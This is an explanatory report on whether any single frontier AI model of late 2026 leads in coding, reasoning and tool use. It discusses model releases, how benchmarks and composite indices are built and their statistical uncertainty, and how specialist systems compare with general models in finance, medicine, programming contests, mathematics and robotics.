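# Whether one general AI model now leads across coding, reasoning and tool use

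## What it would mean for one model to lead

Engineers used to build a separate artificial intelligence (AI) system for each task, such as filtering spam, translating French or playing Go. Today a single model can write software, solve physics problems and operate a web browser. A general model is one that a company offers for many kinds of task, without separate training for each customer or job. The most capable models at any given date are called frontier models. By December 2026 a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were replacing their frontier models every few weeks.

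It is hard to establish whether any one model leads in coding, reasoning and tool use at the same time, partly because the three abilities overlap and partly because "leads" has several meanings. Most release announcements claim that the new model is the best at something, and they make the question seem easier to settle than it is.

### Where general models come from

A general model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, developers run an enormous quantity of text and code through it, and the network repeats a single exercise: given everything so far, assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the token that really came next was x_t, the penalty is

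−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The penalty is close to zero when the network gave the true token a high probability, and large when it gave it a low one. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process on new text. Predicting the next line of a proof takes different knowledge from predicting the next line of a contract or a Python file, so the network becomes broad because it has to predict all of them with the same parameters.

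A network at this stage continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a simple program if a computer can check the result, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests.

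Pre-training gives all the abilities a common source, which is a reason to expect them to improve together and one model to lead in all of them. But people choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, so a company that spends most of its effort on programming tasks may end up ahead only in programming.

Enough extra training of this sort produces a specialist system, one that developers build or further train for a single domain. The software company Cognition made its SWE-2.1 coding model by applying reinforcement learning to another developer's general-purpose base model, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, a news aggregator. The boundary between general and specialist models is not sharp. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists "specialized models" for video, music, virtual worlds and robots separately from the general Gemini model, but the robotics model is also called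 Gemini.

### The models in question

Anthropic has two candidates, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable 5.2 as a model for the hardest technical problems. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and only approved organisations can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as matching the previous Fable on most work. The company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work, so even within one company the best model depends on the job.

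OpenAI similarly divides its range, with Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It released both on the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

Google released its Gemini 4 series in stages. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access to what was then the company's latest frontier model. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) followed four weeks later, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a cheaper model for coding and analysis. A fourth model, Hydrogen, also dates from November, according to *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (EconoTimes, 4 December).

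Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the only open-weight model in the group, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was already public in July 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a White House adviser accused Moonshot that month of copying the abilities of an Anthropic model.

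Meta also has a claim to be on the list. In October it launched a family of models that it says can compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Meta puts its Muse Wonder model level with ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

| Model | Maker | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
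| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September 2026 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 12 October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | November 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | between July and early December 2026 |

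Five of these models appeared within ten days in November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, on 29 September, according to its own list of releases. A statement about which model leads is therefore of little use without a date. It also covers only publicly available models, since companies keep stronger or newer ones to themselves for a time. Anthropic used an unreleased model earlier in 2026 to produce a computer-checkable version of a famous proof, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*.

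### Effort, agents and harnesses

A model's name alone does not say what produced a test result. At least two other things matter.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. At a high setting, the model first generates a long stretch of intermediate text, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start over. The settings have names like low, medium, high and max, and they differ greatly in how much time and money they take. *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Fable 5.2 at max effort took an average of 44.1 minutes per task, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. It generated 275 million tokens over the whole set of tests, against a median of 72.8 million. These results don't quite describe Fable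 5.2 at lower settings.

The other is the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A bare model only takes in text or images and puts out text. To do anything else, it needs a program that detects when its output is a command, runs the command, and feeds back the result as input. Its tools are the things it can reach this way, such as a terminal, a browser, a business application, or a programming interface (a channel through which one program sends requests to another). Tool use means acting through such software. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, acting through tools and reading the results.

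Agents can start other agents. According to Deutscher, Anthropic had Fable 5.2 build an operating system, and the model divided the work among 1,000 agents, which finished in about eight days.

The harness and the model can improve independently. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding product, and credited the two together with making computer tasks 1.9 times faster. The combined figure doesn't show how much of that gain came from the model. Good test reports name the harness and the effort setting, as Artificial Analysis did for its coding results on GPT-6.2 ("Codex harness at max effort").

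A product named as one model can use more than one. When a safety filter in Fable 5.2 flags a request about biology or cybersecurity, the request goes to an older, weaker Opus model (a "fallback"). Customers can also set up Opus 5.5 to get advice from Fable 5.2 when it gets stuck. In judging which model leads, it is practical to treat the product under its public name as the competitor and to note when a second model did part of the work.

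### Three abilities and one bug

Coding, reasoning and tool use are narrower as measured abilities than in everyday speech, because each means success on tasks that somebody can score. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

- Coding is the ability to write or change software so that it does what the task asks. The grader typically runs the software against tests.
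- Reasoning is the ability to get from the information in a problem to a correct conclusion through several dependent steps. The grader compares the conclusion with a known answer, or checks the argument.
- Tool use, as an ability, is getting a job done through other software. The grader looks at the state in which the agent left things: whether the right file exists, or whether the invoice went to the right customer.

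In an ordinary repair, an agent might get a complaint that an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice, along with a copy of the shop's code and a terminal. It has to start the program and place a test order to reproduce the fault, which is tool use. The fault shows up only on orders with a discount code. The agent searches the files for every place that computes tax and finds two. It then has to work out why the second one matters, which is reasoning. Perhaps the discount function returns a price that already includes tax, and the checkout adds it again. To check, the agent prints the price at each stage, which is tool use again. Then it rewrites the discount function, which is coding, and reruns the shop's tests. A refund test now fails because refunds relied on the old behaviour. The agent has to decide whether the test or the repair is wrong, and either way it has to write more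 code.

At the end, the grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. This would probably count as a coding task in the benchmark. But a model could fail it by misusing the terminal, misdiagnosing the fault or writing bad code, and it would score zero in each case.

Published tests mix the abilities in this way. Anthropic classes Humanity's Last Exam as a reasoning test and reports results for a version in which the model may use tools. The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis includes a question-and-answer test, and GPT-6.2 Sol lost ground on the index mainly because its answers on that test left out key facts, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Few people would call that a weakness at programming. A benchmark is labelled by the ability its tasks rely on most, so a model that tops a coding benchmark may do so because it handles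 tools well.

### What "the best model" can mean

Company announcements seldom specify what a model is best at. Anthropic called Opus 5.5 "the new leading model" without naming a field. *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, described it as both the company's most powerful model to date and a rival to its top-tier system. Those descriptions are an odd pair if "most powerful" means ahead on everything. OpenAI was more specific when it said it believed GPT-6.2 Astra to be the best model in the world for scientists, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). That claim covers one field and could be true even if the model trails in office work.

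A **lead in every domain** is the strongest of the usual readings. It means having the highest score in coding, reasoning and tool use. To establish it, a tester needs at least one sound benchmark in each domain, with the current versions of all the main rivals tested on it. A single loss refutes it, so it also matters who decides which tests count. The results table on Anthropic's own page for Fable 5.2 shows how hard this standard is to meet. Fable 5.2 is ahead in most rows, but Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on a test of business workflows. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the winner depends on the scoring method. Fable 5.2 comes first when graders score against a rubric, but Opus 5.5 comes first by Elo rating, which ranks competitors from head-to-head comparisons. Several rows have no figure for any other company's model, and OpenAI's main entry is GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra replaced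 eight days after the launch of Fable 5.2.

A **lead on average** is easier to achieve, because it requires only the highest combined score, which a model can have while losing in some domains. In an invented example, model A scores 90 in coding, 60 in reasoning and 60 in tool use, while model B scores 70, 68 and 66. A leads on average, 70 to 68, although B is better at reasoning and tool use. If coding counts for a fifth of the total and the other domains for two fifths each, B leads instead, 67.6 to 66. A model can even lead on average without coming first in any domain, if it is a close second in all of them and each of its rivals is strong in some but weak in others. Showing a lead on average requires a common set of tests, stated weights and some reason to think the weights sensible. Composite indices, which compute one number from several benchmarks, supply the first two. On 17 November,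 Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first on its index of nine tests, while GPT-6.2 Astra led on one of the nine, a test of scientific research.

A **clear lead** has to be larger than the test's measurement error. Part of that error comes from chance in which tasks the test includes. If a model succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is roughly √(p(1−p)/n), or about 5 percentage points for 100 tasks and a success rate near one half. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gap has to reach about 14 points to pass the usual 95% threshold. With 1,000 tasks, a gap of between 4 and 5 points is enough. Giving both models the same tasks normally reduces the error in the difference, since a hard task tends to be hard for both, and repeated runs also help.

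Small gaps between the top models are common. In the summer of 2026, Fable 5 at its maximum setting scored a fraction of a point higher than Opus 5 on a coding test that the software company Cursor runs in its own harness, but it cost about twice as much per task. A gap that small does not by itself show that Fable 5 is better at programming.

Even a lead in every domain can be due to chance. If three models were equally good and luck alone decided three separate tests, one of them would still win all three about one time in nine. A sweep by narrow margins is therefore weak evidence that one model leads, even without contamination, which is the exposure of a model to test questions or answers. The most convincing evidence would be a clear lead in each domain, on tests run under the same conditions by someone with no stake in the outcome.

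### Why forecasters care

If AI models' abilities advance together, forecasters could use one good measure to track both progress and risk. They could fit a trend to an ability that is easy to measure well, then use that trend to estimate when models will reach some level in an ability that is hard or dangerous to test.

If coding, reasoning and tool use advance separately, a forecaster could infer little from a year of fast progress in coding about how soon agents could run an office, and each ability would need its own tests and forecast. This matters most for abilities that people could misuse. Anthropic restricts Fable 5.2 because it judges the model's skills in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry advanced enough to help someone mount wide-reaching attacks or build weapons. A regulator who tracked only a general score would be assuming that those skills improve as the score does.

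Whether one model leads and whether abilities rise together are related questions, but answering one does not answer the other. A company with far more computing power than its rivals could lead in all three domains even if its models improved quickly in coding and hardly at all in tool use. Abilities could also rise together across the industry while the best few models stayed so close that a different company came first on each test. No model would then lead in every domain, but a single measure of ability would still work well for forecasting.

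## Specialist systems against general models

Between 2023 and 2025, general models beat systems built for a single field in finance, medicine, mathematics and competitive programming. In almost every case, though, the general model was also larger, newer or better prompted than the specialist, so these results don't show that it won because it was general. When developers give a copy of a model extra training in one field, the copy usually does better in that field than the original.

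### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on about 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, by Li, Chan, Zhu and colleagues, compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, OpenAI's general model. On questions that require several steps of arithmetic on figures from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places in financial documents.

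GPT-4 was much larger than Bloomberg's model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training Bloomberg's model took roughly a hundredth of that. A finance model of GPT-4's size might well have won, but the comparison didn't include one.

In medicine, the specialist model led at first. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 further trained on medical questions, scored 86.5% in May 2023 on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored about 82% with an ordinary prompt. Nori, Lee, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model, using a method called Medprompt (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). Medprompt finds the training questions most similar to the one being asked and adds them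 to the prompt, along with explanations that GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4 then answers several times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most common answer is used.

This comparison was also uneven, because nobody outside Google could try Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2, and the method gave GPT-4 medical material during the test, though not in training. The advantage of elaborate prompting didn't last long. In 2024 Microsoft researchers reported that o1-preview, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, beat the Medprompt result with an ordinary prompt.

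### Competitive programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual programming contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, divided among subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. About one in twelve wins a gold medal.

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers at OpenAI compared three of the company's systems. o1 was a general reasoning model. They made a specialist from it, o1-ioi, by adding reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and a hand-designed routine for choosing what to submit:

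1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run every program on them, and group the programs whose outputs all match.
3. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. The researchers tuned the penalties on past olympiads.
4. Submit the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask.

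o3, a later general model, had no such routine. It received each problem whole and generated 1,024 programs, of which the researchers submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. They also rated the systems on simulated contests from CodeForces, a website for competitive programmers.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 points, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
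| o1-ioi without the routine | 1807 | 156 (random choice of programs) |
| o1-ioi with the routine | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The gold threshold was about 360 points, so o3 passed it and o1-ioi fell well short. But specialisation had raised o1-ioi's rating 541 points above that of o1, which shares its base model. o3 was rated another 510 points higher without specialisation, after much more training. Its olympiad score also came from a later, retrospective run, while o1-ioi had competed live. The paper shows that a new general model beat an older specialist, but not how much the same specialisation would have added to o3.

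o1-ioi's main weakness was in choosing among its own programs. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362.14, just enough for gold. o3 had picked up some of the missing skill in training. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow, simple program alongside the fast one and compared their outputs.

Researchers soon returned to hand-designed routines, this time applying them to general models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the IOI 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model from OpenAI. Like the OpenAI team, they generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups.

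The same group, at the chip company NVIDIA, then returned to training specialists. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 contest problems, had a general model write reasoning and solutions for them, and trained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to imitate the results. The smaller model, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, also went through reinforcement learning. With a single attempt per problem, its score on IOI 2025 rose from 21.7% to 48.5% of the available points. The larger model, which uses 55 billion parameters at a time, had scored 45.5% before specialisation.

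The larger model benefited less from the training but more from the routine that followed. It submits ten programs per problem, feeds the subtask scores back to the model, and repeats this for five rounds. On IOI 2025, training raised the larger model's score from about 273 points to 304, and the routine raised it to 502.

The team ran a version of this system during IOI 2026, before the problems became public. It worked under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, though it used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the olympiad did not supervise it. Ficek and colleagues believe it was the first time an AI system had beaten the top human on an IOI problem set.

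In single attempts at IOI 2025, the specialist scored lower than GLM-5.2, the general open-weight model whose solutions the final system had learned from. GLM-5.2 scored 66.0%, while the specialist scored 59.4% after that training, and less once the team had compressed it to run faster. The researchers didn't put GLM-5.2 through the same five-round routine, and they compared their systems only with other open-weight models. Despite the specialist's apparent win, a strong general model with the same routine and processors might have scored higher.

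### Mathematics

Google DeepMind applied two specialist systems to the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and was trained by reinforcement learning using the results of those checks. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives geometric facts from fixed rules. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Unlike the student contestants, the systems had people translate the problems into formal language for them. They also took up to three days on some solutions, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

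A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits.

General models had clearly overtaken the 2024 specialists under stricter rules, although on different problems and with undisclosed amounts of computation. It is less clear how general they were. Google had given Deep Think extra training on mathematical reasoning, a curated collection of solutions, and advice on how to approach olympiad problems, while OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation during the test. The gap has widened since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark.

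### From several model lines to one

For a while the leading companies sold the abilities separately. In early 2025 an OpenAI customer chose between GPT-4o for quick answers and the o-series for hard reasoning. GPT-5, released in August 2025, put both under one name, but a router still sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Anthropic had already released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a single model that could answer at once or reason at length first.

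OpenAI soon split coding into a separate model again, releasing GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training for long programming tasks, in September 2025. Several more Codex models followed. OpenAI merged the two lines in early 2026. It described GPT-5.3-Codex as combining its best coding with the broader knowledge of GPT-5.2, and then built that coding ability into its main model, GPT-5.4. It later introduced GPT-6 Astra as a single flagship for computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work.

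Merging abilities into one model can reduce quality. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba stopped offering quick and slow answers in one Qwen3 model and trained two separate models, because it expected better quality from each. A merged flagship model can also improve unevenly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, but no higher on the firm's Coding Agent Index.

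Coding-only models now come mainly from smaller companies, which sell them on speed and price. In Cursor's own tests, its Composer model, introduced in October 2025, ranked behind GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was about four times faster than models of similar ability. Cognition's SWE-1.5, from the same month, scored about 40% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, against about 44% for Sonnet 4.5, but generated text up to 13 times as fast. Their successors, such as SWE-2.1, start from stronger base models. But according to OpenAI, Cognition also adopted GPT-6 Astra on its launch day, which suggests that Cognition didn't consider its own models a full replacement.

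### Robots

Specialist and general models are hardest to rank in robotics. The usual specialist is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A researcher told Scientific American that to train one, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and the model learns from the recordings.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind on 10 November. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them in the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report. Google didn't disclose the number of attempts or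 how long they took. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) adds that, according to the robot's maker, Apptronik, a few weeks of further training greatly improved performance, which dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

A broader test of general language models followed two weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, the model gets five practice episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes.

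The gap between 96 and 61 doesn't show that the specialist is better, because the Mercedes-Benz robot had weeks of preparation for one job on real hardware, while Astra had five rehearsals for each of ten jobs in a simulation. Google's specialists also do much worse on some other tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates for the July version, Gemini Robotics 2, of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 32% for a task with a dustpan. Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, across more than 200 real tasks.

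*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it tests both kinds of model on the same tasks, using a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. When general models chose each movement themselves, the best one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. The researchers then let the general models supervise MolmoAct, a specialist robot model, by accepting, changing or replacing its proposed movements. Success rose sharply, but on the 40 standard tasks every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview in particular overruled MolmoAct too often.

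The result changed on three new tasks that the researchers made, which MolmoAct could not do at all. Some general models succeeded a few times, but only Mythos Preview, the strongest of them, solved a significant share. So although MolmoAct was better at tasks it had practised, Mythos Preview was better at noticing when that practice no longer applied.

Speed is another obstacle for general models. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could give fewer than one every two seconds. Even with the simulation paused between commands, no model could get the humanoid to stand up from the floor. They also found that a model's score depends as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model. It is therefore risky to treat Astra's 61 as progress on the July results, because the two tests use different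 tasks and controls.

General models do better when the work is mostly writing code or planning. In a test by Anthropic, Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog and finished every task that a human team had completed, at least ten times faster than the team. On Artificial Analysis's AA-Robotics, which uses physical robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75. The firm is adding harder tasks because models from OpenAI and Anthropic can now do most of the basic ones.

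### Where specialists still have the advantage

Predicting a protein's shape is a job for specialist systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence, compares it with related sequences from other species, and predicts the coordinates of the protein's atoms. It learned to do this from a large public archive of measured structures. A general model can help a biologist choose a protein and interpret the result, but the practical way for it to get an accurate structure is to run AlphaFold or a similar system.

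Board games reward a different kind of specialisation, fast search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself and examined tens of thousands of chess positions a second, while conventional engines examine millions. A language model that reasons in text considers far fewer. At a chess tournament for language models in August 2025, o3 won every game, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen judged it about as strong as a casual club player. Newer models are probably stronger, and any model with a terminal could run a chess engine instead.

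Specialist models are cheaper to run for narrow tasks done in large numbers. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy on "moment finding", which means spotting the instant in a video when something happens, such as a cup becoming full. That is close to the results of much larger models, at four times their speed and with a fraction of the computation. A robot pouring coffee can't wait for a slower frontier model to respond. Some robots also need a model that runs on board, and the on-device version that Google DeepMind (2026) released in July adapts to a new robot body with a few hours of data.

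Even in robotics, general models can handle dangerous requests better than specialist ones. 凤凰网 reports that in Google's test of requests that disguise dangerous instructions to a robot, the general Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%, while the specialist Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%.

### Why general models caught up

One explanation is that a company selling one model for every purpose can spend far more on training it than a bank or a hospital could justify for its own field. BloombergGPT's hundredfold disadvantage illustrates this. But scale is not decisive. NVIDIA's small contest model beat a general model from the same family that had 18 times as many active parameters.

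Another explanation is transfer, where practice on one kind of task improves performance on others. OpenAI's o3 offers some evidence, since it improved on o1 by 22.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, without any of the contest-specific routines. But contest programming and software repair are similar tasks. In the robot experiments by Berman and colleagues, letting models reason for longer made little difference to most results and sometimes made them worse, so skill at reasoning in text doesn't carry over everywhere.

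A more specific explanation points to reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. A developer can give a model millions of attempts at proofs and programs, while physical robots are slow and break things, which may be why general models overtook specialists in mathematics well before robotics. The method has limits even in programming. NVIDIA's version generates 16 attempts at each problem and gives a reward r of 1 for a full solution and 0 otherwise. In essence, what the model learns from attempt i depends on

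r_i − (average r over the 16 attempts)

If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, the difference is zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves in some attempts but not all. Ficek and colleagues found that imitating a general model's solutions raised their small model's IOI 2025 score by 25 percentage points, and that reinforcement learning afterwards added less than two.

Sceptics reply that general models are trained on many specialist task sets, so "general" describes the product more than the training. This argument has considerable merit, since Deep Think was given olympiad solutions and GPT-5.4 incorporated the coding ability of the Codex line.

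The reply can't be a complete explanation, because Mythos Preview managed some kitchen tasks that the robot specialist had never learned. But if it is even partly right, a lead in coding, reasoning and tool use at once would depend on one company having prepared best for all three.

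## Composite indices and which model tops them

Claude Fable 5.2 has led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since Anthropic released the model on 9 November 2026. It scores 65 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 62. On GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Claude Fable 5.2. Both results can be right, because a composite index depends on which tests its makers choose and how much weight they give each one.

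### How Artificial Analysis computes its score

Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index on 27 October 2026. This version has nine evaluations in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, also from Artificial Analysis, gives the same weights for version 5.0.1, a small update that followed in November.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks | What the model does |
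|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | Produces documents for long business projects |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | Runs workflows across simulated business applications |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | Answers questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | Changes the code of open-source projects |
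| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | Completes technical jobs in a terminal |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | Carries out research workflows in a terminal |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | Solves research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | Answers factual questions or admits ignorance |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | Answers expert questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge |

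These categories don't match coding, reasoning and tool use very well. In six of the nine evaluations, which carry 70% of the weight, the model uses tools such as a terminal, business applications or a place to run its own code. The other three, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, require answers without tools. A model that reasons well but handles tools badly would therefore lose points in three of the four categories.

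The calculation has three steps:

1. Run every evaluation at a stated effort setting, some of them three or five times, and average the results.
2. Put each result on a scale from 0 to 100. Most are percentages already. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts with the formula 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000, cutting off anything below 0 or above 100.
3. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.

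On AA-Briefcase, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 converts to 65.6, which adds 9.8 points to its total. Another 100 Elo would add 0.75 points. The conversion can therefore decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scores 61 and its predecessor, Carbon, scores 60. Neon's AA-Briefcase rating was 1700 and Carbon's was 1609, which adds about 0.7 points to Neon's lead, so most of that lead could have come from this test.

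The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka works through the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. These scores average 26.05, and the model's official total is 26.0. Small mismatches like this come from rounding and from Artificial Analysis freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index. The published rating can keep changing as new competitors arrive.

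AA-Omniscience counts toward the index in two parts. Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, counts for 10%. Another 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. Despite its small weight, the hallucination rate makes a sizable difference among the leading models. Carbon's rate was 11% in late October, while Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This difference lowers Astra's score by 2.4 points relative to Carbon's, but Astra still finished two points ahead.

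A model's score also varies with its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. Rankings of the leading models normally compare their top settings, where costs also differ greatly. Fable 5.2 scored 65 at $26.54 per task, the highest cost of the 73 models in its comparison group, while Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at max effort.

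Artificial Analysis publishes the totals as whole numbers, and a gap of one point means little. The index's main weakness is its reliance on small tests. Terminal-Bench-Science and the CritPt subset make up a quarter of the index but have only 110 tasks between them. For a model that succeeds about half the time, chance in the selection of tasks gives the total a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, even without counting AA-Briefcase. The gap between two models then has a standard error of about 2 points. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is probably real but, by this estimate, not conclusive.

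### Who has held first place

Twelve models or pairs of models have led the index since August 2025.

| First place from | Model | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, then GPT-5.1 | 103 days |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Seven weeks at most |
| By January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Until early February |
| Early February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About two weeks |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, level with GPT-5.4 from March | 63 days |
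| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 47 days at most |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 45 days |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 39 days |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | About ten days, then level with GPT-6 Astra |
| Between 22 September and 27 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 days at most |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 12 days |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 26 days by 5 December |

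OpenAI's lead in the autumn of 2025 was the longest. Since then, no model has kept first place for more than about two months, and several lost it within weeks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* already predicted that another model would overtake Opus 4.6 in coding. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had come out at almost the same time, and Artificial Analysis had not finished testing it.

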